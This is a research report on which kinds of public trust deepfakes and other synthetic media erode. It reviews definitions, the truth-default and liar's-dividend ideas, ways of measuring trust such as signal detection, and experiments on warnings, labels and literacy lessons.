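# Which kinds of public trust synthetic media erodes, and which hold

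## What synthetic media is and what it would mean for trust to erode

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. Much of this material deceives nobody. Examples include a film scene with a dead actor, a museum guide with an invented face, and a synthetic voice for someone who cannot speak because of throat cancer. Worry about trust centres on deepfakes, which are synthetic audio, images or video that falsely depict a person or event and look or sound authentic. The word comes from a Reddit user who posted in 2017 on a forum about making pornographic videos, and its meaning has since spread well beyond pornography.

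Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky observe in *Deepest Fakes* (2026) that a deepfake is fake in two ways. It depicts an event that never happened, and it passes for a camera or microphone recording. A painting of an imaginary battle also depicts an event that never happened, but nobody mistakes it for footage. A deepfake is persuasive because it passes for a recording, which viewers have long treated as a trace left by the event itself.

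Lawmakers and scholars disagree about how much the word should cover. *Ready or not, here I come. How synthetic media challenge epistemic institutions* (Godulla and Hoffmann, 2025) limits it to artificial depictions of real individuals. The definition in the EU's AI Act also covers objects, places and events, if the result would falsely appear authentic. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers only intimate images of identifiable people, while Chinese rules cover nearly everything AI generates, including text. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026), which compares these laws, notes that a broader definition requires platforms to moderate more content.

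The choice of definition also changes what a researcher counts, so two studies of "deepfakes" may cover rather different material. Geise and colleagues, whose study Godulla and Hoffmann summarise, examined more than 1,800 Instagram posts from German parties in the 2025 federal election and found 68 synthetic images, none labelled. Many portrayed "ordinary citizens". If those citizens do not exist, the images would not meet a definition that requires a real individual, but would meet one that covers any false scene passing for a photograph.

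Video generators have improved quickly. According to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), built-in sound is now standard, clips commonly run for 15 to 30 seconds, and one of the three best models has open weights, so anyone with the hardware can download and run it. Faisal (2026), in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*, describes a Chinese model released on November 24 that produces dialogue, sound effects and music in the same pass as the picture and accepts up to ten images, five videos and five audio clips as input. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi introduced in *Genie 4* (2026), generates scenes live, with sound and natural human motion, as the user moves through them. OpenAI launched a video model with synchronised dialogue in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) and withdrew the product in April 2026, but similar tools are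 still available.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of text only, reports signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 webpages in a random sample from July 2026. The share was above a third among pages published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to Constantin's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). The Japanese blogger kaztaira, in *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査* (2026), gives Pew's breakdown by domain: 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, 1% of .edu pages and 0.8% of American government pages.

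A software classifier labeled these pages, so some of the labels are wrong, and a page that AI helped to write may be accurate. The number of pages also doesn't show how many people read them. But AI text is about ten times as common on commercial sites as on university or government ones, so how much of it readers see depends a good deal on which sites they visit.

### When a loss of trust does harm

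In this report, trusting a source means relying on it for the truth. A reader trusts a newspaper when he believes its report that a minister has resigned, a juror trusts a doorbell recording when she accepts what it shows, and a daughter trusts a voice on the phone when she sends money because it sounds like her father's. Each example belongs to a different domain of trust, meaning a setting in which people rely on others for the truth, such as news, politics, courts or personal dealings. Someone may rely heavily on others in one domain and hardly at all in another, so the question of whether trust has fallen has to specify a domain.

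A fall in trust is not harmful in itself. If half the videos in a feed are fabricated, a viewer who stops believing the feed has learned that it is unreliable. Falling trust does harm when people doubt true reports, genuine recordings or honest callers. Showing that synthetic media have damaged trust therefore requires establishing both how much people believe a source and how much it deserves to be believed. A poll in which fewer people say they believe what they see online measures only the first.

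### The truth default and what switches it off

People usually believe what others tell them, without considering that they might be deceived, unless something makes them suspicious. The communication scholar Timothy Levine calls this the truth default. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, illustrates it with the confederate, a research assistant who poses as a participant in a psychology experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the deception. Their detection rate is near zero, whereas people asked to tell truths from lies are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

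A request of that kind switches off the default, but people still lean towards belief. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that even participants whom experimenters have warned about possible lies believe more messages than they doubt. A visible motive for lying, a tip from a third party or a story that clashes with known facts can also switch off the default. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, an experiment with statements about sexual harassment, supports the point about motives. Most participants who had no background information judged all three statements true. Information suggesting a motive to lie lowered belief, except when the statement itself was of high quality.

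Levine first saw people's tendency to believe others as lazy thinking, but later came to see it as useful, because communication could not function without it and most people are honest most of the time. The experiments Levine reviews fit that view. Suspicious people catch more lies but also wrongly reject more truths, so their overall accuracy stays about the same.

The gains and losses from doubt cancel out when lies and truths are about equally common, as they tend to be in a laboratory. Suppose a warning makes viewers ten percentage points better at spotting fakes and ten points worse at recognising genuine clips. If half the clips are fake, overall accuracy does not change. If one in ten is fake, accuracy falls by eight points (a gain of 0.1 × 10 against a loss of 0.9 × 10), and if nine in ten are fake, it rises by eight. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but some do more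 harm than others. A person who hangs up on a real bank clerk loses a few minutes, while one who believes a false clerk may lose their savings. Levine therefore recommends trust where honesty predominates and being deceived does little harm, and suspicion where deception is common or does serious harm.

Levine based the theory on interactions between people. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) extends it to AI and misinformation, on the same principle that people don't consider whether content is true unless something triggers them to. If the extension holds, a deepfake that nobody detects misleads its viewers but leaves their trust intact, and trust can fall only when people learn about that fake or about fakes in general. The effect should also depend on how broad the discovery is. Learning that someone forged a clip of one senator is a reason to doubt that clip and perhaps whoever posted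 it, while hearing that any video may be a forgery is a reason to doubt every video, including the genuine ones.

### The liar's dividend and the forecasts of collapse

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Chesney and Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. In their account, someone recorded doing wrong claims that the recording is fake, and an audience that would once have dismissed the claim now hesitates because it has learned that recordings can be faked. Nobody needs to make a deepfake for this to work. The dividend grows, they wrote, "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger, so campaigns to raise awareness can also make false denials more believable.

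Donald Trump tried something like this in 2024, when he falsely claimed that photographs of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake, as Diamantis and colleagues recount. Such a denial produces a liar's dividend only if some people believe it, and experiments have since tested whether people believe politicians' denials.

Chesney and Citron predicted that deepfakes would not only give liars a new excuse but also erode trust in elected officials, judges, juries, government agencies, religious institutions and campaigning organisations. They expected news organisations to hesitate to report real events for fear of publishing a forgery, and the decay of truth and trust together to leave more room for authoritarian leaders. Others went further. Commentators quoted by Diamantis and colleagues foresaw a "war on reality". According to AlgoSoc's summary, the philosopher Don Fallis called deepfakes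 an epistemic threat because people lose much of their ability to learn new things about the world when anyone can forge visual evidence. In 2025 Godulla and Hoffmann were still forecasting general uncertainty and mistrust of the media and other institutions that society relies on for knowledge, and they thought new norms for establishing truth would probably take decades to develop.

Much of this argument relied on scenarios. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a scoping review from 2025, describes an abundance of literature "speculating about the harms". The scenarios were plausible, but they showed only what could happen, and Chesney and Citron's opening case shows both the danger and its limits. In 2018 somebody altered a photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people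 believed it. Chesney and Citron gave three reasons why the damage stayed limited: the original picture was already in wide circulation, journalists were paying close attention, and the fakes were poor. Better generators have since removed the third limit, but they don't stop an original from circulating or a journalist from checking it. Anyone predicting a collapse of trust therefore needs a further reason to think that those protections will fail as well.

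Diamantis and colleagues expect courts to cope even if no test can tell fakes from genuine media, because courts have always had to deal with lying witnesses and doctored photographs. They think people will stop taking recordings at face value and pay more attention to where a recording came from and what other evidence supports it. AlgoSoc also allows that deepfakes might push institutions to restore their legitimacy. Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge rested on recordings in the first place. How trust has changed so far is an empirical question, though, and the competing forecasts can be turned into testable predictions.

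### Three rival predictions

The bleakest of them is general decline, in which doubt about recordings spreads until people trust less in every domain. Evidence against it would include steady trust in a domain where people have met or heard about many fakes, and experiments in which people who have just seen a deepfake still believe genuine material of other kinds. Media credibility had been falling for decades before deepfakes, as AlgoSoc points out, so a decline that only continues that trend is no evidence that synthetic media caused it.

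Domain-bound decline is the more modest prediction that trust falls in some settings and holds in others. The settings must be named in advance, because otherwise any uneven pattern would seem to confirm it. The truth default and the González case suggest that trust should be most fragile where people judge by look or sound alone, know little about the sender and have no second way to check. It should hold where a known institution vouches for the material or an opponent has the motive and means to challenge it. Evidence that trust fell similarly in both kinds of setting, fell mainly in the second, or fell in neither would count against the prediction.

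The third view, reallocation, is that trust moves from weak sources to strong ones. When a video no longer proves much by itself, the reputation of whoever publishes it matters more, and people turn from anonymous accounts to outlets with a record of being right. The prediction fails if reliable outlets lose as much trust as unreliable ones. It also fails if people abandon weak sources without relying more on strong ones, since that is withdrawal. "Strong" has to mean accurate by some independent check, because the prediction would be true by definition if it meant only "widely trusted".

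Trust could decline in one domain while being reallocated in another. For example, people could come to trust unknown callers less while news readers shift towards established papers. A general decline in trust is harder to combine with either pattern.

Choosing among the three takes four steps, in order. The first is to decide how to measure trust, because survey answers about "the media" and decisions to hang up on a caller can move in opposite directions. The second is to identify the cause, since people may grow wary after seeing fakes, after hearing warnings about fakes, or for political reasons unrelated to AI. The third is to read the evidence in each domain separately, because each has its own kinds of source and means of checking. The forecast comes last because it has to extend a pattern already found in the separate domains.

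## How to measure a loss of trust

Whether a study finds that synthetic media lower trust depends on four choices by the researchers: what they ask people to trust, what they expose people to, what they count as trust, and how long they wait before measuring it. Two studies that differ in any of these choices can get opposite results without contradicting each other.

### The object of trust

People can trust or doubt a single item, such as one video, or the outlet or person who published it. They can also trust or doubt a medium, such as video or social media, or an institution, such as the press or the government. Tsfati, Strömbäck and colleagues (2022), in *Going Beyond General Media Trust*, add the topic of the coverage, and note that Swedes trust news about immigration less than news about health care. They found that trust in coverage of particular topics predicted correct political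 beliefs better than general trust in the media did.

Vague questions bring out more distrust than specific ones. Daniller, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Trust in the Press in a Changing Media Environment*, randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to four versions of the same questions. One group answered about the press, with no outlet named, and the others about the three big network news programmes, the outlets they used most themselves, or the outlets they thought other Americans used most. Trust was lowest when the question named no outlet and highest for people's own sources, which 79% trusted most of the time or just about always. Daniller and colleagues think people answer a vague question with whatever they recall most easily, and they recall bad behaviour more easily than good.

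The same problem affects long trends. The General Social Survey has asked Americans about their confidence in "the press" since 1973. By 2014 confidence had fallen by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the experiment, people who answered about the network programmes scored 0.14 higher on that question than people who answered about the press in general. If Americans in the 1970s took "the press" to mean a few mainstream outlets and now think of whatever comes to mind first, the change of meaning could account for over 60% of the decline. This estimate is rough because nobody can check what respondents were thinking in 1973, but it is a good reason not to attribute the whole decline to lost trust in mainstream journalism. Average trust can also fall through a composition effect, when people use more low-trust sources but trust each source as much as before.

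Whether trust rises or falls can depend on which kind of news people are asked about. In two experiments in *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust*, people who saw news coverage of misinformation came to trust news on social media less and print news more. A single question about "the news" might have shown neither change.

Deepfake experiments vary in the same way. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* lists eight studies that found measurable effects on belief. Some measured how credible people found the fake message, some measured opinions of the politician it showed, and some measured trust in news or social media. These are separate effects. If people think worse of a politician after watching a deepfake of him, the fake has influenced them, but that doesn't show that they trust video less.

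### The exposure

A fake that nobody detects affects trust through its content. Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *False failures, real distrust*, showed Americans and Singaporeans an AI-generated picture of a collapsed bridge in their own country, presented as a social media post. The Americans who saw it reported more distrust of the government than a comparison group that saw nothing. But a real photograph of a collapsed bridge might have had the same effect. To measure what the fakery added, researchers need a comparison group that gets the same kind of bad news from a real photograph or a written report.

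The other two exposures, learning that something was fake and hearing talk about fakes, work by making people suspicious. Such talk may come from a news report, a school lesson, a politician's denial or an explainer video. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed Canadians a video of this kind in *Echoes of Doubt*.

Many experiments show participants a deepfake and also tell them it was fake. If both happen before participants rate the news, either could have lowered their trust. Researchers can separate the two effects by assigning participants to different groups. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment with 1,250 British participants. Four groups watched a deepfake of a supposed witness, with or without a warning, and with an introduction that either built up or undermined the witness's credibility. A fifth group saw no deepfake. Comparing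 warned with unwarned viewers isolates the effect of the warning, and comparing unwarned viewers with the fifth group isolates the effect of the deepfake. To learn how a warning affects belief in genuine material, researchers would also need to warn some people and show them only genuine videos.

Loss of trust also depends on the amount of exposure. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, ran two online experiments with 2,735 Americans and varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83%. People who saw a higher share trusted the news less. However, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, note that outright falsehoods are rare on social media compared with true content. Results from the upper end of that range are therefore better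 evidence about a future feed with far more false news than about an ordinary feed today.

### Stated trust, behavioural trust and the delay

Stated trust is the trust people report in surveys. Behavioural trust is the reliance they show by what they do, such as visiting a site, paying for it, sharing a clip or sending money to a caller. The Benton Institute's *“My” Media Versus “The” Media* describes the apparent paradox that Americans' stated trust in the news media fell for years while their news consumption rose. Part of the explanation is again the object of trust, since people rate the media they use more highly than the news media in general. In the American Press Institute's *My media vs the media*, 17% of Americans called "the news media" very accurate, but 34% said so of the news media they used most often. Even so, *News media trust and its impact on media use* (2020) says it is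 unclear how much trust matters for which media people use.

Behaviour also needs interpreting. Some people read a newspaper they distrust to learn what the other side is reading, and visits can fall because of a new paywall. Behaviour is most informative when a mistake would be expensive, since a person about to transfer their savings has a strong reason to act on what they believe. It helps to collect both kinds of evidence from the same people, as a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* did.

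Most experiments measure trust in the same session as the exposure to synthetic media, which makes the cause clear but doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Measuring later shows whether it lasts, but elections and scandals also change trust in the meantime. A follow-up therefore needs a comparison group that lived through the same months without the exposure.

### Separating better judgement from more doubt

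Researchers can ask people to judge a set of true and false items and count the correct answers, but this count mixes two things. Truth discrimination is the ability to tell true items from false ones, and response bias is a general tendency to call items true, or to call them false, regardless of what they are. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that two people can get the same score even if one believes everything and the other believes nothing.

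Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates them. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply it to news with two numbers. H is the share of true items that a person calls true, and F is the share of false items that the person calls true. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

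c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first formula gives discrimination, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell true items from false ones and rises the easier the person finds it to tell them apart. The second gives response bias, c, which is how true an item has to seem before the person will call it true. A negative c means the person leans towards belief, and a positive c means they lean towards doubt.

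Suppose a group of people judge some news items, watch a warning about deepfakes and then judge another, equally difficult set. Before the warning, z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29. The full results are:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True items called true (H) | 80% | 71% |
| False items called true (F) | 40% | 29% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.09 | 1.11 |
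| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy if half the items are true | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy if 95% of the items are true | 79% | 71% |

People's ability to tell true items from false ones has hardly changed, but they no longer lean towards belief. Belief fell by 11 points for false items and nine points for true ones, so a researcher who tested only false items would call the warning a success, while one who tested only true items would call it harmful.

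The warning's net effect, like that of suspicion in general, depends on how common falsehoods are. In a feed of 1,000 items, 950 of them true, the warning would stop a typical viewer from believing five or six false items but make them reject about 85 more true ones. The warning lowers accuracy in any feed where more than 55% of the items are true.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games designed to help players spot misinformation. When the true and false news items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players answered "false" more often to both.

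Instead of using these formulas, many researchers ask people to rate each item on a scale, say from 1 to 7, then subtract the average rating of false items from that of true ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object that this difference also depends on how people use the scale. Higham once marked student essays in Canada, where the average mark was about 70%, and had to lower his marks after moving to Britain, where 62% was more typical, even though his opinion of the essays had not changed. In the paper's simulation, raters with the same ability to tell true from false got a difference score of 1.0 when they spread their answers over the whole scale and 2.2 when they mostly chose 1 or 7.

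Higham and colleagues recommend a measure that uses only the order of the ratings. For each rating from 7 down, the researcher plots the share of true items rated at least that high against the share of false items rated at least that high. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. This area barely changed between the simulated groups.

d′ is easier to grasp as a percentage of correct answers. For a person with no bias toward answering "true" or "false" and equal numbers of true and false items, a d′ of 1.1 means about 71% correct, and a d′ of 0.25 means about 55%. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, people telling real headlines from misinformation with AI-generated images had a median d′ of 0.25 without help and 0.40 after specific tips. The tips helped, but the improvement corresponds to only about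 three more correct answers in a hundred.

Short tests make these figures unreliable. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used four true items and only two false ones, so each participant's score on false items could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Researchers also have to replace scores of 0% and 100% with nearby values, because z is infinite at both. Under a rule that Batailler and colleagues cite, 100% becomes 87.5%, so someone who judges four true and four false items perfectly gets a d′ of 2.3. Using 99% instead gives 4.65. The sign of c can also mislead, because the cyber hygiene paper and Tulin and colleagues both use negative values for a leaning towards "false", the reverse of the convention above.

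The choice of items also affects response bias. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news, but they doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. Levine reports the opposite bias, towards belief, in lie-detection experiments. However, most of the false headlines came from fact-checking sites. In three American papers that used headlines collected automatically from news outlets as they appeared, people leaned towards belief. People were also much more sceptical of news that went against their politics, though no worse at telling whether it was true. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) treats this "myside bias" as a separate reason for believing false claims. A difference in c between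 groups that judged the same items is therefore much better evidence about trust than a single value of c, which may only reflect the headlines the researchers picked.

### Common errors

Surveys often find that people worry about deepfakes, which commentators often mistake for distrust. The wording of the questions makes the two easy to tell apart, because questions about worry name a danger and questions about trust name a source. A woman may fear that fakes will fool her neighbours and still believe her own newspaper. People do tend to think worse of what others read. In the experiment by Daniller and colleagues, respondents named more partisan outlets when listing other people's sources than when listing their own, and trusted those outlets less.

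Another error is to assume that exposure to deepfakes causes distrust because people who remember seeing more of them are less trusting. *The Role of Self-Efficacy and Intellectual Humility* (2025) relates people's perceived exposure to deepfakes to cynicism about the media. Such a link could mean that deepfakes make people cynical, but cynical people may also mistake more genuine videos for deepfakes and so remember seeing more of them. A study is open to this error if it relies on a question such as "how often have you seen a deepfake?", which nobody can answer accurately if good fakes go unnoticed.

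With records of what people viewed, researchers don't have to rely on people's memory. *Misinformation in action* combined such records with repeated surveys and linked visits to fake news to lower trust in mainstream media, but also to higher confidence in political institutions among moderates and conservatives. Unlike random assignment, this method can't establish the cause, since people who are losing trust in mainstream media may go looking for alternatives.

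A failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists when the sample is small, and this is easy to miss when a paper reports "no effect" without a margin of error. Ahmed and colleagues found that the bridge picture raised distrust among 303 Americans by 0.29 points on a five-point scale but made no significant difference among 310 Singaporeans, and suggested that deepfakes are more destabilising in the United States. A rough calculation from their figures shows that the Singapore data are also compatible with a rise of about 0.2 points, and that a sample of that size would miss an effect as large as the American one about half the time. The two countries' results differ by 0.34 points, with a margin of error of about 0.38, so the experiment does not firmly establish that the countries differ.

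Readers could also mistake the American result, a same-day effect, for a lasting one. Participants rated their distrust in the same survey in which they saw the picture, and nobody asked them again. Words like "erode" and "undermine" suggest a lasting change, so when a study uses them, it is worth checking for a second, later measurement.

Finally, asking people whether something is true can suspend their default assumption that it is. Without a prompt, people consider whether something is true less than 10% of the time, according to work by Clare and Levine that Tulin and colleagues cite. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed British participants five videos of the actor Tom Cruise and then asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those whose set included a deepfake, 32.9% said yes, but so did 34.1% of those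 who had watched only genuine videos, so the first figure is not evidence that people detected the deepfake.

Other participants learned in advance that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of them picked out the deepfake and no other video. Asking about truth can also hide an effect, because the question influences the comparison group too. If the question alone makes everyone suspicious, a warning can't raise suspicion much further. Researchers can best avoid this by measuring a reaction, such as whether people share a clip or act on what it shows, before anyone mentions truth or fakes.

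### A checklist for any study

1. What exactly did people say they trusted, or show that they trusted? A result about "the media" may not hold for a named outlet.
2. Did they meet an undetected fake, learn that something was fake, or hear about fakes? If they had more than one of these exposures, look for separate groups.
3. What did the comparison group see? If it saw nothing, the story in the fake may explain the result.
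4. Did the researchers control or record the exposure, or did they rely on memory?
5. Did they measure trust, or only worry?
6. Did people judge true items as well as false ones? If so, find H and F and recalculate accuracy for a realistic share of true items.
7. How many items did each person judge, and which sign of c means doubt?
8. If the study found no effect, how large an effect does its margin of error still allow?
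9. How long after the exposure did the last measurement take place?
10. Had anyone mentioned truth or fakes before people answered?

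## Whether the fakes or the warnings about them lower trust

Two people might refuse to believe a genuine photograph of a flooded hospital for different reasons. One shared a fabricated disaster picture last month and felt foolish when a friend pointed it out. The other has never knowingly seen a fake but has watched several news reports about how convincing fakes have become. A survey would record the same distrust in both, but removing fakes from the feed would have helped only the first, and another awareness campaign could make the second more doubtful.

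If the fakes themselves lower trust, it should fall as they spread. If talk about fakes lowers it, trust could fall even in a country where few fakes circulate, and it could recover when news coverage of fakes declines.

### Bare warnings

In November 2023, Tulin and colleagues showed Canadians explainer videos that resemble the warnings people get from the news. They randomly divided 897 adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about how someone could use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make a fake news article and a realistic picture of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched a video about using the same tools to write and illustrate a poem about a car made of potatoes. The third group watched nothing. Neither video explained how to recognise AI-generated material. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four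 false and AI-generated, and answered whether each event had ever occurred.

People who had watched the political video called roughly 56% of news items false, compared with 52% for those who watched no video (an odds ratio of 1.16). The increase was about the same for genuine and false news, and people did not get better at telling the two apart. Both groups did little better than guessing, with discrimination scores (d′) of 0.14 after the political video and 0.12 without a video.

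After the art video, the odds were 1.11 times as high, which could be chance (p = 0.18). The two videos' effects also did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.66), so the experiment does not show whether people become doubtful only when they hear about deception or also when they just see what the tools can do. Participants' comments suggest that hearing about deception mattered. Most people who saw the political video said it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe, while most of those who saw the art video were unworried.

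Even the effect of the political video is less certain than the odds imply, because they come from a regression that treats each person's eight answers as unrelated, although someone who doubts one item is more likely to doubt the next. An analysis that counts each person once gives a response bias of 0.07 without a video, 0.19 after the art video and 0.22 after the political one, where a positive number means a lean towards answering "false". Those differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Tulin and colleagues also suggest that years of public warnings may already have made people suspicious by default, because even the group without a video leaned towards "false". But that lean was small enough that it could be due to chance. People who had never heard of generative AI also called more news false than people who had, which counts against the idea that knowing about the technology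 causes doubt, though the two groups probably differ in other ways.

Older experiments also support the main finding. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports experiments from 2020 that placed a written warning directly above political videos. The warning said that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, and that a computer could now make people appear to say things they had never said. In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a face-swapped copy. Without the warning, viewers could not tell which they were watching. The warning raised belief that the clip was a deepfake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale among those who saw the deepfake,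 and by 0.73 points among those who saw the real recording.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position for his party. Among 1,925 people who knew Romney was a Republican, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. Those who saw the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to agree that he had ever supported women's access to abortion. The warning clearly did harm here, because it led some people to reject good evidence and left them with a less accurate idea of a politician's record.

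These effects are larger than those in Canada, perhaps because the warning about deepfakes appeared directly above the video, where viewers may reasonably take it as a comment on that video. The effect was smaller for Romney (0.26 points) than for the unknown actor. That fits the prediction that trust holds better when viewers know something about the speaker, although the two experiments differed in other ways, including how strange the politician's proposal was.

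Warnings about misinformation in general have the same effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, nearly all of these reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Gentler versions that the researchers designed, such as news coverage that put the threat in proportion, did no better. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant.

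Two further results from that study suggest the damage is limited. Most of the messages did not change trust in institutions such as journalists and scientists, and when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. So one warning makes people doubt the next few things they see, but the doubt wears off within a week. Repeated warnings over several years might have a more lasting effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

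### Seeing the fakes themselves

There is less evidence on whether fakes lower belief in genuine news without any warning. Preliminary findings in *Content Matters* (Miotto, Priante and Li, 2024) suggest that they can, at least when the deepfakes carry disinformation. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Miotto, Priante and Li, 2025) reports an online experiment on news from reliable sources, which people normally find more credible and share more. Convincing deepfakes on the platform reduced this advantage, especially when the platform labelled them. The labels did not reduce engagement with the deepfakes.

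By Levine's account, a deepfake that nobody notices should not affect trust in the news beside it. Perhaps some viewers became suspicious on their own and the label alerted the rest. If so, a warning could lower trust more than a fake does, since a single news report can alert millions of people who have never seen a deepfake.

### Lessons that show people what to look for

Some lessons make people better at spotting fakes, but warnings alone do not. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson among 1,112 Americans. Each participant then judged 15 images, five of them real photographs and ten AI-generated. A replication with 561 other people followed. Each cell in the table gives the figure from the main trial, then the one from the replication. The d′ values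 are rough because they are calculated from group averages, not each person's answers.

| Lesson | Fakes identified | Real images recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% / 68% | 84% / 83% | 1.28 / 1.45 |
| Written tips | 69% / 80% | 83% / 78% | 1.44 / 1.60 |
| Tips with example pictures | 74% / 81% | 80% / 83% | 1.49 / 1.84 |
| Game of finding the faults | 66% / 78% | 81% / 75% | 1.30 / 1.43 |
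| Practice with feedback | 60% / 69% | 84% / 85% | 1.26 / 1.54 |
| How image generators work | 64% / 72% | 84% / 80% | 1.37 / 1.43 |

The lesson that gave tips with example pictures worked best, raising the share of fakes that people identified by 13 percentage points in both studies. It is less clear whether it also made people doubt real photographs. Geissler and colleagues could not rule out a change of more than five points in the recognition of real images for any of the lessons. In the main trial, people who had the picture lesson recognised 80% of the real images, compared with 84% without a lesson. The margin of error around that difference runs from a gain of one point to a loss of nine. This result is inconclusive, though Geissler and colleagues count it as evidence that the lesson added no doubt. The replication is more encouraging, since the picture lesson did not reduce recognition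 of real images there.

The game did worse. In the replication, its players identified more fakes but recognised only 75% of the real images, a statistically significant drop, and their d′ was no higher than that of people who had no lesson. They had become more inclined to answer "fake", like the players of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*.

The successful lessons taught people about five kinds of visible fault, including merged fingers, shadows that don't match the light and objects that could not work. The picture lesson also pointed to each fault in an example, such as a saucer floating beneath a cup with no hand holding it. Knowing about merged fingers gives people a reason to doubt one picture and accept the next, while hearing only that fakes exist can make them more suspicious without helping them choose what to suspect. The trial supports this explanation, because the lesson on how image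 generators work, which mentioned no faults, did not significantly improve detection.

Lessons may also need to include real pictures. Geissler and colleagues discuss an earlier course by Chen and others that trained people repeatedly on synthetic faces and made them more inclined to call faces synthetic. Chen's group suspected this was because the course showed no real faces. In the newer trial, only the practice lesson included real photographs, and people who took it recognised real images at least as well as those who had no lesson. But ten rounds of practice were too few to improve their detection of fakes. Nobody in the trial received both the tips and real photographs for comparison, which looks like the obvious combination to test next.

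The trial may make the lessons look better than they would be in everyday life. All the participants, even those who had no lesson, knew that some of the images were fake, which may have hidden any doubt that the lessons added. The tips also depend on generators continuing to make the same mistakes. The researchers made most of the example pictures with DALL-E 3, an older generator, and say they were not fully photorealistic. Once fakes have normal hands, a viewer who checks the fingers and finds nothing wrong could trust a fake more. The benefit also faded, and two weeks later the main trial found no significant advantage for any lesson, while in the replication only the picture lesson still helped.

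Neutral information about AI seems to do little harm. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave half of a random sample of 3,861 British adults a short text before they read a news article. The text explained that AI could write like a person and produce realistic images, and that online news media had started using it. People who read the text rated the article just as accurate as people who had not. The sample was large enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The text may have had no effect because it did not mention deception. The study also used a single article about government policy, and people might react differently to a feed full of striking pictures.

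### Labels on AI-generated items

Unlike a warning about a whole class of material, a label applies to one item. The British experiment used an article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of the readers, it ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report. Wang and colleagues found that this label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on the five-point scale, although the article's text was the same. The label also made readers slightly less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it.

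The label did not make readers more concerned about misinformation online. Concern is different from distrust, but the result suggests that a label on one article need not alarm people about everything else. The penalty for the article itself also depended on readers' familiarity with AI. It was about 0.24 points among people who had not read the neutral text and 0.08 among those who had. Some of the distrust may come from overestimating AI's role. In an experiment by Altay and Gilardi that several of these papers cite, people doubted headlines with AI labels, even true ones, because they assumed that AI had written the whole article.

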